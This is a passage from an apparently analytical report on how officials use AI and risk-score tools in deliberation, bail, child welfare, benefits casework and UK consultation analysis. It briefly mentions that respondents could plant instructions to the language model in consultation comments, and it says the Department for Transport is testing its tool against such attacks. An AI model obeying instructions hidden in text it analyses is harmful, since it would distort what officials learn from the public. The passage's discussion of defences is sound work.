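Tessler and colleagues found the opposite in their small groups. They used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other, then estimated the weight of minority opinions in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. Their weight rose to 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, probably because dissenters had objected to the first version.

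*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that this result holds only on average and argues for rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion. An average weight of 0.36 could mean that half the groups gave their minority a weight of 0.60 and the other half only 0.12. The measure also records which way a statement leans but not which reasons it includes. A statement about Mill Street could lean towards the opponents of closure because it mentions lost trade, without mentioning carers.

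One remedy is to show the dissent. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends that developers represent diverse views without false consensus, and judge systems by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. A group statement could end with the main objections, the number of people who raised each one, and links to their own words. These additions would make the statement longer and probably less popular, which is a reason not to choose statements by approval alone.

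Another is to let people correct how the system represents them. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, participants could click "Disagree with prediction?" to change their own position on the map. Corrections matter because the model put only 82% of interviewees on the right side of a proposal. If 70% of residents supported the closure and the model misplaced 18% of each side, the map would show 63% support. But people can correct their position only if they come back to look at it. When a council wants to know what residents think of a finished proposal, it can ask them to vote. Predictions are more useful for comparing many early drafts, because nobody would want to vote on each one.

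People can also learn to write proposals that take account of other views. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a practice tool from 90 AI-conducted interviews. A user drafts a policy, sees a model's prediction of how many interviewees would support it, and revises the draft to gain more support. In an experiment with 44 university students, some could open interviewees' profiles and hear their reasons, while others saw only the distribution of predicted support. All could win a $50 bonus for the most popular proposals.

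Both groups reached predicted support of about 70% to 75%, but students who could hear the interviewees acknowledged opposing views in an average of 59% of drafts, compared with 31% for the other group. Students who could hear the interviewees also rated their understanding of other people higher, at 5.6 against 4.7. One student without access to the profiles described adding words to "mask the meaning of the statement". Ravi and colleagues did not test whether students would later write better proposals without the tool, so students may have taken arguments from the recordings without learning a lasting skill.

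The equal levels of support point to a risk in any system that selects statements by predicted approval. A vague proposal can score as well as one that deals with people's objections, because each reader can interpret it in their own favour. Nearly every resident might approve of "Mill Street should be safe and accessible for everyone", but the council would still not know whether to let the carers through.

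## Field studies: judges and caseworkers who receive AI recommendations

Unlike the laboratory experiments, field studies examine decisions that can send someone to jail or take a child from a parent. However, researchers often cannot tell which of those decisions were right. Most of the systems in these studies calculate a simple score from a person's records and are far less capable than current language models.

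### A randomized trial of bail recommendations

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomized trial at the criminal court of Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on the person's age and criminal history. The PSA scored the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gave a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula then combined these with other information to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

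The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The percentages below are based on their counts for 1,891 cases.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
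| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The recommendation therefore changed who received cash bail but barely changed how many people did. To judge whether this was an improvement, the researchers had to overcome the "selective labels" problem, which is that no one can observe what would have happened to people who received cash bail if they hadn't.

Randomization solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people. Without recommendations, the judge gives 700 of them signature bonds, and 150 of those commit a new crime while 550 do not. With recommendations, 720 receive signature bonds, and 140 commit a new crime while 580 do not. Because people were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would have committed no new crime if given a signature bond. Since 30 more of them received one with recommendations, the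 judge must have set about 30 fewer unnecessary cash bails. The judge also gave signature bonds to 10 fewer people who went on to commit a crime, so the recommendations prevented about 40 errors. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many errors the judge made in either half.

In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's error rate. They also estimated what would have happened if every decision had followed the PSA. Some of those outcomes are unknown, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even the best result had more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions, while the number of missed offenders did not clearly differ.

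Whether that makes the algorithm worse overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. When the researchers counted any new crime as the bad outcome, the judge was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then committed a crime. Below that ratio, they could not tell which was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any weighting they tried. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge. It received only the facts that go into the PSA and nothing from the hearing, so its result is weak evidence of how a current model with the full case file would do.

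These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial and concern one judge and one tool. They are still good evidence that a recommendation can change an official's decisions without making them more accurate. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the PSA was to show it only for people with high scores and a violence warning, which lowered the error rate by just one percentage point.

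### How judges depart from risk scores

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. One analysis they discuss combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

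This may be partly because the tools are only moderately accurate. When one person would miss court or reoffend and another would not, the six pretrial tools in another review gave the first person the higher score 64% to 73% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Most tools in use rely on old statistical methods, and better algorithms might achieve more. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, a machine-learning system that made the bail decisions itself could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But judges might not have followed the system if it had only advised them.

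*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but the researchers could not detect any gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, a defendant's age, marital status and employment all predicted that judges would be more lenient than the tool advised, while Black defendants received longer sentences than its advice implied.

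These departures need different responses. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high score may accept the prediction and still think young people deserve leniency. That is a value judgement, and a more accurate score would not change it. Longer sentences for Black defendants with the same recommendation suggest bias, which a court should investigate. A court that counted only how often judges followed the tool could not tell the two apart. An interface could help by asking judges to record whether they disagree with the prediction or with the recommendation based on it.

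Judges in these studies override the tools so often that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance. But a judge can reject 30% of recommendations and still follow most of the wrong ones, which would mean a low r0 in the team-accuracy formula. In the bail trial, a separate analysis of the overrides gave no sign that the recommendations had helped the judge reject the wrong ones.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

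The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Hotline workers decide which families the county should investigate. Since August 2016, they have seen the county's 1-to-20 risk score, which draws on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will enter foster care is high enough, the screen marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

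For part of this time, a technical fault made the tool read some of its inputs as zero and display wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done. The study covers 11,802 reports to the hotline from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those that the tool had marked by mistake. They also caught many scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Of these investigated families, more than half of those whose score should have been higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

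This does not prove that workers noticed the errors. A worker who never looked at the score would also investigate families with higher correct scores more often, because their records are more worrying. But the workers did take the tool into account. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. They seem to have combined the score with what they learned from the call and the records. Even so, they investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly flagged, although some of those calls may have justified an investigation anyway.

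De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill. The tool showed no reasons for its scores. If it had listed the facts it used, workers might have found the fault, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Linking each fact to the original record could reduce that risk.

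Findings on racial disparities in Allegheny County depend on which decisions are compared. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in racial disparities. Another study, extended by its researchers in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), compared workers' decisions with the algorithm's and found that workers reduced the disparities. Both findings can be true if the algorithm alone would have widened the disparities and workers prevented this.

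### A child-welfare trial that found benefits

A similar tool did help in a Colorado county. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomly chose the families for which child-welfare teams could see a risk score. Teams of about five people heard the details of the call, could then look up the score, and discussed the case until they agreed. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

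Children in families with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The researchers used hospital records for all the children, whether or not anyone had investigated the family, which avoided the selective-labels problem. The evidence for the main result, a difference in an index of six kinds of hospital visit, is not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 22. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them.

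Teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated about as many families as before and no more of those with high scores. The tool used families' past contact with the authorities but no information about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the history already summarised, teams paid more attention to what had changed in the family. The gains were mostly in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, although the trial did not test this directly.

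The bail trial and the Colorado trial differ in so many ways that we cannot say which difference mattered. The Colorado teams used a tool that saved them a search through records, and team members could question each other's reading of it. In the bail trial, the Dane County judge decided alone and received a recommendation as well as scores. A city that wants advice to inform a discussion might therefore try showing a summary of the relevant history without a recommendation, and test whether decisions improve.

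The Colorado screen displayed the score prominently and the predicted chance of foster care in a corner. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance and a score of 20 meant 48%, so a five-point increase more than tripled the risk. Workers knew that the scale was uneven, but they seem to have discussed only the score. Someone who sees 20 out of 20 could easily forget that about half of such children will not enter foster care.

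### Why officials differ from laboratory participants

In many laboratory tasks, the person and the AI see the same picture or text, so the person has little reason to disagree with an AI that is usually right. Officials, by contrast, often have information that the AI lacks. A hotline worker hears how frightened a caller sounds, and a judge sees the defendant. Having this information helps only if they use it well. In a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges improved on the algorithm's recommendations, and these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will return to court.

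Officials also answer for some errors more than others. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but when a judge sets unnecessary bail, nobody can prove that the person would have behaved well. Accountability can therefore make officials more cautious without making them more accurate. None of these field studies varied how accountable officials were, so they cannot show how much this matters.

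Single laboratory sessions also miss the habits that officials form over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, only 51 of which dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. The paper defines four effects that a trial should separate. Suppose a caseworker makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 without a tool, 88 when first using it, 83 after six months, and 76 if the tool then breaks down.

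| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | −5 |
| Global | Long use against no use | +3 |
| Skilling | Losing the tool after long use against never having had it | −4 |

A one-day trial would show a gain of eight correct decisions but not the later losses. A trial that switches the tool on and off from case to case, as the bail trial did, can overstate the gain. The caseworker's 83 correct decisions with the tool might be compared with the 76 she now makes without it, which would show a gain of seven when the real gain is three. Researchers checked the bail trial for effects that carried over from one case to the next and found none, but their test may have been too weak to detect them.

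Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by giving some officials the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. They tested this design with simulations, so their paper does not show whether officials usually start checking a tool less, start ignoring it or learn when to trust it. Stevenson and Doleac report in a working paper that Virginia judges appeared to use the risk scores less over time. This is evidence against growing over-reliance on a moderately accurate score, but officials may still become less cautious with a language model that is rarely wrong.

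### Field evidence on language models

There is much less field evidence on language models, and the clearest example concerns caseworkers who help people claim public benefits. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers test questions about benefit rules, with or without suggestions from a chatbot. Caseworkers without suggestions were right 49% of the time. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions from 53% to 100% to measure how it affected the caseworkers' answers. Because this was a test, no client depended on those answers.

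The same researchers took part in a wider evaluation that included a 14-week workplace pilot in Los Angeles. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. That figure comes from the randomized trial, so it does not measure whether clients in the pilot received better advice. Caseworkers also tended to use the chatbot less over time. They may have learned the rules, found the chatbot unhelpful, or gone back to old habits, and each would require a different change to the interface.

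In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues report that newer staff gained more from the chatbot than experienced staff. Chen and Esposito work for Nava, which developed the chatbot, so an independent trial would be valuable. New caseworkers have the most to gain from good suggestions, but they may be the least able to recognise bad ones, since they lack the experience that seems to have protected families in Allegheny County.

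Much of the research on judges and language models still relies on simulation. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent whether or not the defendant seemed sympathetic, while sympathy had influenced the judges. Because the study tested the model in place of a judge, it cannot show what a judge would do after reading the model's draft, or whether the judge would notice a misstated precedent in it.

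### Time for review

Officials can use their experience and private information only if they have time to examine a case. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contractors (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal access to systems and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping people in the loop.

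Rojas was talking about IT and network security, where software can monitor what an AI agent does and may be able to stop it. Automatic monitoring is a worse substitute for human review when an agency decides whether to investigate a family, because the software may not detect a wrong decision. But staff cuts can weaken human review at such an agency too, even if it still requires a person to approve every decision.

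Suppose three workers share 15,000 hotline calls a year and spend 20 minutes on each. If the county cuts one job, the other two workers will have about 13 minutes per call. The county could still truthfully report that a person reviewed every case, but workers might no longer have time to open the records that let them correct a wrong score. An authority that relies on human review should therefore publish how many minutes reviewers have for each case, and test whether they catch fewer errors when they have less time.

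A good tool can give some of this time back. The Colorado score summarised a family history that workers would otherwise have had to piece together from several databases, which may have left them more time to discuss the new allegation. Workers keep that benefit only if the agency lets them spend the saved time on the same case. If managers assign more cases instead, workers will have a better summary of each family but no more time to find out what it omits.

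## Government evaluations: officials reading public consultations through AI

The Mill Street official has one afternoon for 4,000 comments. UK government departments have the same problem on a larger scale, because they run about 600 consultations a year and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Two British teams have built tools that use language models to sort responses into themes, and both have published evaluations. *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers Consult, which the Incubator for AI, a government team, built for use across departments. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers CAT, which the Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute. In both evaluations, officials worked on live consultations.

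### From free text to a count of themes

Analysts usually read a sample of responses, write a list of themes, and then go through all the responses, marking the themes in each. Consult follows similar steps. A language model reads every response to a question and proposes themes, and the policy team edits and approves the list. The model then labels each response with the approved themes that appear in it, a step called theme mapping. Officials get a dashboard showing how often each theme appeared, and can open the original responses.

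According to DSIT's *Consult*, the science ministry's public record of the tool from May 2025, the tool also rewords themes that take a side to make them neutral, and separately labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The theme "Carers' access" could therefore include both residents who fear losing their carers and residents who think carers can walk the last hundred metres. An official who looks only at the theme's count can't tell how many people hold each view.

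CAT runs language models over the responses several times, in a different random order each time, and merges the themes they propose. It also looks for "golden insights", points that few people raise but that may matter for policy. Officials can read why the model created each theme and trace a merged theme back to the themes it combines. They then read a random sample of responses and drop, reword, merge or add themes. In the department's example of 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, officials should start by reading 120 responses to be about 95% confident of seeing every theme that appears in at least 5% of responses. Several models then vote on which themes apply to each response, and the official receives a percentage and confidence interval for each theme.

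How themes are merged matters as much as how comments are counted. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents research in which Turobov and Coyle used a script to send 63 United Nations documents to a language model one at a time. The model produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine. They concluded that whoever writes the criteria for merging decides which themes exist. If 900 Mill Street comments about displaced traffic form a single theme, it may top the list. If the official splits them into noise, danger to cyclists and slower buses, with 300 comments each, all three will rank below "lost trade" with 400, even though the comments are counted correctly in both cases.

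### The Consult evaluation

The Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation by the Department for Work and Pensions about health and disability benefits. Reviewers saw one response at a time, with Consult's themes already ticked, and could change the ticks before saving. 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses to 17 questions. Two reviewers separately checked each of the first 17,000. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the lists of themes, and a single reviewer checked each of the remaining 70,738.

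In the single-review phase, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses. In the double-review phase, the two reviewers ended up with identical themes for 65%. The Incubator for AI also calculated F1 scores, which give credit for partial matches. For one response,

F1 = 2 × (themes both chose) ÷ (themes the tool chose + themes the reviewer chose).

The score is 1 if the two sets of themes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Three Mill Street comments could produce these scores.

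| Tool's themes | Reviewer's themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| School safety, displaced traffic | School safety, displaced traffic, carers' access | 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8 |
| Lost trade | Lost trade | 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1 |
| School safety | Cycling | 0 |

The average is 0.6. F1 weights every theme equally, so a tool that always missed carers' access could still score 0.8 on comments like the one in the first row.

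Consult's average F1 was 0.816 against a single reviewer, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult's mapping was at least "as good as a human process". The reviewers' changes also had little effect on how themes ranked by frequency. Among the 140 themes that appeared in at least 5% of responses to a question, the average theme moved half a place, and only four moved more than two places.

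The median review took 19 seconds, but many responses were very short. Responses reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in under ten seconds. The reviewers also added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so they did look for themes that Consult had missed. But to find a missing theme, a reviewer has to compare the response with the whole list, and a few seconds may not be enough for that.

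### Why agreement with a draft is weak evidence

In both phases, every reviewer started from Consult's answer, so the scores don't show which themes people would have chosen by themselves. If two reviewers each leave 73% of the tool's answers unchanged, and decide what to change independently of each other, both will leave the answer unchanged for only 53% of responses (0.73 × 0.73). The two may therefore agree with each other on little more than half of the responses, even though each agrees with the tool on 73%.

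This calculation holds whether or not the tool is right. Even if the tool attached the wrong themes to every response, and reviewers changed 27% of them at random, it would still agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

Very good reviewers would produce the opposite result. If the tool made clear errors in 27% of responses and both reviewers corrected all of them in the same way, the reviewers would agree with each other every time but with the tool only 73% of the time. The Consult scores therefore suggest that reviewers often made different changes. Perhaps Consult made few clear errors and the reviewers differed over borderline cases, or each reviewer missed errors that the other caught.

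Reviewers seem to have changed many of the same responses, as we would expect if some of Consult's answers were visibly worse than others. If two reviewers had made changes independently, they would both have changed the same response about 7% of the time. Even if they always made the same change, their answers would then have been identical for at most 61% of responses, but the actual figure was 65%. Reviewers may instead have made fewer changes in the double-review phase, for which the Incubator did not report how many answers they left unchanged.

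The comparison between 0.816 and 0.710 is also weakened because the scores come from different phases. When the Incubator separately tested responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult's F1 against reviewers was between 0.42 and 0.46 in the double-review phase and about 0.86 in the single-review phase. The Incubator did not explain this improvement. Its cause, possibly better lists of themes, may also account for part of the difference in the main results.

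The evaluation's check for bias also depends on the reviewers. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 on responses from people who did not. The similar scores are reassuring about the errors reviewers noticed, but they can't show whether reviewers missed more of Consult's errors for one group.

DSIT describes an earlier test of Consult in which two policy advisers labelled 200 responses to each of three questions and a senior colleague decided the right answers. The advisers matched their colleague's themes 70% to 73% of the time. Consult did so 62% of the time, which was also how often the advisers matched each other. Consult therefore did somewhat worse than the advisers. The test was small, gave no credit for partial matches, and used an earlier version of the tool, so it does not contradict the later result. But it is a better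 kind of comparison because the people did the labelling themselves.

### Blind and live tests of CAT

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In its blind evaluation, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's output, and the department then compared their analysis with CAT's. In its live pilots, officials edited CAT's output, and the department compared the edited version with the original.

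| | Blind evaluation | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's final themes that CAT had found | 75% | 90% |
| Questions in the test of themes | 11 | 32 |
| Mapping F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Responses in the test of mapping | 9,098 | 720 |

Working unaided, CAT missed a quarter of the themes that people had found, and 43% on its worst question. About half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs. Some of these may have been invented, and others may have been real points that people overlooked. The department could not tell how many there were of each, because another language model did the matching.

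Anchoring may not explain the whole difference between 0.75 and 0.93. The live pilots used different questions, and an upgraded model for most of them. The officials also worked with themes that CAT had helped to write, while the blind evaluation used themes written by people. Crowd-workers did most of the labelling for the blind evaluation, and some of the disagreements may have been their mistakes. On the three blind questions that the department's researchers labelled, CAT's average F1 was 0.82.

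The department also measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. On one question, kappa was 0.77 between researchers who worked without CAT, but only 0.60 between CAT and a researcher. In a survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, where reviewers edited CAT's output, kappa was higher between CAT and a person (0.92) than between two people (0.75). Anchoring would produce this pattern, but each comparison rests on about 50 responses, and the questions were very different.

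The blind evaluation provides better evidence for CAT. On all eight questions that crowd-workers labelled, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with one another. The workers had not seen CAT's answers, so anchoring cannot explain this, as it could if they had edited CAT's draft. A tool that made fewer careless mistakes than the workers would produce the same result. If two people each label a theme correctly 90% of the time and err independently, they will agree with each other 82% of the time, but each will agree with a perfect tool 90% of the time. The results suggest that CAT was at least as consistent as a crowd-worker, but not that it matched a policy researcher.

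### A randomized test with planted errors

An authority could measure anchoring by giving reviewers the same responses and list of themes, then randomly assigning half to start with empty boxes and half with the tool's draft. Beforehand, experts would agree on the right themes for a small share of the responses, and researchers would plant errors in the drafts for those responses.

Suppose the researchers tick "lost trade" in the drafts for 200 Mill Street comments that do not mention trade. Reviewers who start with empty boxes tick it by mistake on 4% of these comments, while reviewers who see the draft leave it ticked on 34%. Seeing the draft therefore raises the rate of wrong ticks by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven. The researchers should also remove correct ticks from other drafts, because reviewers may find it harder to notice a missing theme than a wrong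 one.

The same test would also show how often the draft helps. A tired reviewer starting from empty boxes might overlook a sentence about carers in a long comment, while the tool's draft would already have that theme ticked. The authority should keep showing drafts if reviewers gain more correct themes from them than they lose to errors they fail to correct.

The Consult team could have run part of this test without recruiting more people. Two reviewers checked each of the first 17,000 responses, and both saw Consult's answer. If one reviewer in each pair had labelled the response without seeing that answer, the team could have compared the labels people chose with and without it. Labelling from scratch would have taken longer, but doing it for a tenth of the responses would have been enough for a useful estimate.

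### What a count of themes leaves out

Even a perfect mapping would lose some of what people wrote, most easily the rare arguments. Consult's reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as "None of the above", which the Incubator took as evidence that the lists had not missed any common theme. That conclusion is reasonable, but the lists could still miss a theme as rare as the 12 comments about carers, which make up only 0.3% of the Mill Street total.

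CAT's golden insights could preserve such comments. In the live pilots, CAT had found 90% of the golden insights in officials' final lists. But the department tested this feature only by asking officials to edit CAT's output, and an official who reads 120 of the 4,000 comments has about a 30% chance of seeing any of the 12 about carers. A stricter test would be to add a few comments that make a rare argument to a copy of the data and check whether CAT reports that argument.

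A count also doesn't show how much an issue matters to each person. In the campaign responses about disability benefits that the Incubator tested separately, one question was about how losing a disability payment would affect the respondent's life or someone they cared for. Someone who would lose her home and someone who would cancel a holiday could each count once under "financial hardship". An official can show this difference by quoting responses in the report, as long as somebody has read enough of them to choose well.

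Organised campaigns make raw counts harder to interpret. Bowthorpe (2026) reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* that the UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses to a 2023 consultation as the work of bots and excluded them. Almost all of the excluded responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Of the remaining responses, 79.6% supported the plans for disposable vapes, according to a newspaper report quoted by Black (2026) in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* If all the bots opposed those plans, the raw count would have shown less than 20% support, and even an AI tool that read every response correctly would have reported a false majority against them.

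Campaigns by real people need different treatment, because someone who submits a standard letter may sincerely hold the view it expresses. The Independent Commission's *Interim summary of responses*, on the water industry, names the campaigns whose survey responses it considered and discloses that an AI-assisted tool supported the analysis. A dashboard could also show each count with and without campaign responses. The official could then see how much a campaign had changed the ranking, though neither count would measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. Respondents could try to manipulate the tool by writing instructions to the language model in their comments. The Department for Transport is testing CAT against such attacks.

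More views can disappear when someone turns the themes into a short report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined two official summaries from Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. The government used language models to classify the responses, with human review. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the government also took some of the report's text directly from the AI system.

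Mahajan used software to measure how close each of 5,253 submissions was in meaning to the nearest sentence of a six-sentence summary. In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Mahajan reported that the summaries covered the submissions less well than randomly chosen responses did. In a revised version, Mahajan instead finds that the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length, though whether the difference is statistically significant depends on which software is used.

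In both versions of the paper, the poorly covered submissions were concentrated among critical views. In the April version, 88% of submissions in a group about distrust of technology and its oversight fell below the threshold for adequate coverage, compared with none in a group about building public trust in AI. Not all criticism was poorly covered, since fewer than 1% of submissions in a group sceptical of AI in education fell below it. Short or unusually worded submissions also scored lower, so a low score does not prove that a summary ignored someone's argument. But in the revised paper, passages taken from the submissions could cover them better than summaries of the same length, so the need for brevity does not fully explain the gaps.

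### How CAT displays uncertainty

CAT shows a confidence interval beside each theme's percentage. It calculates the interval by drawing 1,000 random samples from the analysed responses and recalculating the percentage for each. The interval shows how much the result might vary if a different but similar group of people had responded. It does not account for responses that CAT may have mislabelled.

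Suppose CAT finds that 300 of the 4,000 Mill Street comments mention displaced traffic. It would report 7.5%, with an interval from about 6.7% to 8.3%. If CAT missed another 100 such comments, the true figure would be 10%, well outside the interval. An official could reasonably take the narrow interval as a sign that the count is accurate, but the interval does not account for the errors that are most likely to matter.

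The department first tried using the model's confidence in each label, but this failed because the model was almost certain about every label, including those that reviewers judged wrong. It now suggests flagging responses on which CAT's repeated runs disagree. This would direct reviewers to ambiguous comments but would not reveal errors that every run makes.

Labelling a sample by hand could give a better estimate of labelling error. The official could label 200 random comments before seeing CAT's themes, then use the differences between their labels and CAT's to correct the percentage and widen the interval. At a minute per comment, this would take less than three and a half hours.

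### Cost, completeness and the right to object

The main argument for these tools is that, without them, people often do not read every response carefully. Departments sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a very large consultation, whereas CAT processes all of them. People also make mistakes. In the earlier Consult test, the advisers made procedural errors on 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping one or putting a label in the wrong place. Consult took three minutes to do work that took people six hours.

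The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or possibly £1.5 million to £4 million a year. Its estimates of past savings assume that people would otherwise have analysed every response thoroughly, so the real saving is smaller where they would have analysed only a sample. Although software has processed every response, an official may have read very few. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how to ensure that officials properly read and consider all responses. This requirement is close to the duty of inquiry in the *Tameside* case.

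The department recommends that officials spend their time reviewing the themes, and treats a formal review of the mapping as optional. Reviewing the themes first makes sense because the tool can't attach a theme that isn't on the list, while a few wrong labels rarely change which themes are most common. But CAT's blind F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 across questions, so a department that never checks the mapping won't know whether CAT does badly on a new subject. Part of the money saved could pay for a small blind sample in every consultation.

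Other proposals concern what the public should be able to expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for standards on transparency and on preserving minority voices, and for open-source platforms that reduce dependence on vendors. Consult's code is already open source. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for AI that summarises what the public has told a government. The summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let readers trace its claims to the evidence. People should be able to contest how it represents them, and the government should connect what it heard to its decisions.

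Consult and CAT do well on traceability for officials, who can open the responses behind a theme. They are weakest on contestability. DSIT's record lists no appeals process for Consult, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions. But Consult can still put a respondent's comment under the wrong theme, and she won't know to complain because she cannot see the theme.

Some newer tools let participants correct the AI. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations and can analyse them while the participants are still in the room, so that they can challenge its interpretation. A city could do something similar online by sending each Mill Street respondent a link to the themes the AI assigned to her comment. It should send the links only after the consultation closes, so that campaigns cannot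 use the themes to adjust their letters. The corrections would also show the official which themes the tool most often gets wrong, although some errors would go undetected because not everyone would open the link.

To meet Noveck's standard on decisions, the council could publish its response to each theme and golden insight, including what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions. The residents who wrote about carers could then see whether their argument had reached the council, even if only 12 people made it.

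## Case reports: asylum summaries, benefit risk scores and military target lists

An asylum interview is often the main evidence about one person's life, so a summary that leaves out an arrest could lead a caseworker to send that person back to danger. A single error matters less in a consultation tool, where putting one comment under the wrong theme barely changes the totals.

Campaigners, journalists and official inquiries have reported on public bodies that used AI or simpler scoring programs for decisions this serious. A single case report can prove that a failure is possible and trace how it happened. It cannot show how often such failures occur, because people investigate decisions that went wrong or look suspicious. It also rarely shows whether officials would have done better by themselves, since nobody decided the same cases without the system.

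### How the Home Office tested its interview summaries

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools that run on language models. Asylum Case Summarisation shortens the transcript of an applicant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. Asylum Policy Search uses the department's own notes to answer questions about the applicant's country. Both use GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

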